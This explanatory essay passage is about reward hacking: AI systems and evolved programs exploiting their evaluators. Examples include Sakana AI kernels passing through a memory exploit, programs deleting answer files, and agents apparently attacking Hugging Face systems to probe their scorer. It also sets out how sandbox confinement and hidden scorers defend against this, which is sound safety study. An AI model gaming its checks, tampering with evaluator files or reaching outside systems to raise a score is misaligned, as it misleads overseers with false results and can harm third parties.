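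Sakana AI then issued a correction, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces in part. The company acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It added that evolutionary search combined with language models is powerful but can also find ways to trick the evaluator.

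Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how an exploit of this general kind can work. A kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from reused memory. If that memory still contains the correct answer from an earlier calculation, the kernel passes. It is also extremely fast, and the score rewards speed.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a later paper by Sakana AI's researchers, acknowledges that existing tests of this kind contain exploitable loopholes and introduces a stricter one, robust-kbench. Researchers can also measure the problem directly by hiding some realistic tasks from the system and checking whether its gains carry over to them, as in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

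The bogus kernels did not harm any outside system, but a company published false claims based on their scores. A narrow score can therefore have effects outside the task because people believe it, even if the system has no goals about the world.

### Exploits without a language model

Evaluator exploitation is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues, collects anecdotal examples from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some instead grew tall and fell over, which produced a high speed.

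In another anecdote, more relevant to AI safety, researchers rewarded programs whose output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave full marks when there was nothing to compare the output with.

The program that deleted the evaluator's files clearly acted outside its allotted channel, which is one of the three tests for a world-directed goal. But the program came from blind variation and had no model of the evaluator or of anything else, so this test alone is weak evidence of a goal. The case also shows that a system does not have to be clever to leave its channel if it can access the files.

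### What lets a score reach outside the sandbox

If a program exploits a rounding error, people can discard the wrong mathematical result, but if it alters files or contacts another computer, the changes remain after the run. Tools, network access, memory across steps, and a generator that can reason about its evaluator make a system more likely to go from the first kind of behaviour to the second.

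FunSearch's language model had no tools and could only write a function. But the programs such a model writes are then run, so restricting the model alone is not enough, especially if any part of a system can steer it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve's users to reject programs that use Python's modules for accessing files and the operating system, to check that the code outside the editable blocks has not changed, and to keep the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see.

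Network access greatly increases what a system can affect, and a formal score can give the system a reason to use that access. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, a program that obtained extra processors could test more candidates within its time limit and would probably score higher. The score would reward gathering resources, even though it measures only a mathematical object. Georgiev and colleagues report no such case.

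Memory matters because many ways of leaving a sandbox bring no reward until the last step. Selection then has no partial improvements to keep, so a search loop without memory would have to produce all the steps in one program. A system that records each completed step can take them one at a time. FunSearch passed on only earlier functions, so a program whose output revealed something about the evaluator would rarely have influenced later programs unless it also scored well. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include the output of earlier programs, so such information could reach the next attempt.

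The online essay *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models exploited the evaluation even on realistic tasks, and that exploitation is considerably worse when they work over many steps, for example when they develop software on their own. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, records explicit cases from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both programming agents.

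A generator that can reason about its evaluator can find faults by reasoning as well as by chance. It may have learned how people usually write scoring code and which mistakes they make, just as AlphaEvolve's generator had learned how to override a language model's instructions. Hiding the evaluator's code helps, but a capable model can still infer a lot about the evaluator from its scores.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how their scorer worked. These were tool-using agents, not program-evolution loops like FunSearch or AlphaEvolve.

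### Confinement and capability

On one reading of this evidence, a narrow objective is enough to keep a system's behaviour narrow if the generator and its programs are confined. AlphaEvolve exploited many evaluators, but in the mathematical cases that Georgiev and colleagues describe, the exploits produced only wrong answers or manipulated simulations. Exact checks can remove many of the wrong answers, and a sealed sandbox prevents the programs from affecting anything outside it. This approach leaves little for harmful outputs to affect, whereas quantilizers try to make such outputs unlikely.

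The other reading is that a narrow score gives a capable generator a reason to act on the world. Every score depends on something physical, such as a file, a processor or a person who reads the result. A system that understands this can raise its score by changing those things instead of solving the problem. The July 2026 incident fits this reading well, because the agents' apparent interest in the outside system came from their interest in the scorer.

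The incident does not show that the scorer alone caused the behaviour. The agents' training may also have made them unusually persistent, and researchers can only infer motives from what the agents wrote and did. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that developers using reinforcement learning have to design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions. A model rewarded for exploits in training may also use exploits in later tasks. FunSearch's generator could not learn to do this during a run because its parameters stayed fixed.

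The two readings are compatible, since the first is about confined systems and the second about systems with ways to act. Together they suggest that a system pursues the results its score rewards, and that its access limits what it can do to get them. A formal score alone is therefore poor evidence that a system's behaviour will stay narrow. The evidence is much better if the system also cannot reach anything outside its task.

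The first reading still becomes harder to rely on as generators improve. People write both the sandbox and the evaluator, and a stronger search is more likely to find any mistakes they made in either. A loop is unlikely to keep a program that leaves the sandbox unless leaving raises the program's score, so the evaluator, its files and the supply of computing time need the most protection.

Confinement also hinders some kinds of research much more than others. A search for cap sets needs no network connection, but an agent that runs laboratory experiments needs equipment, outside information and a record of earlier results. If its designers removed all of these, it could not do the work.
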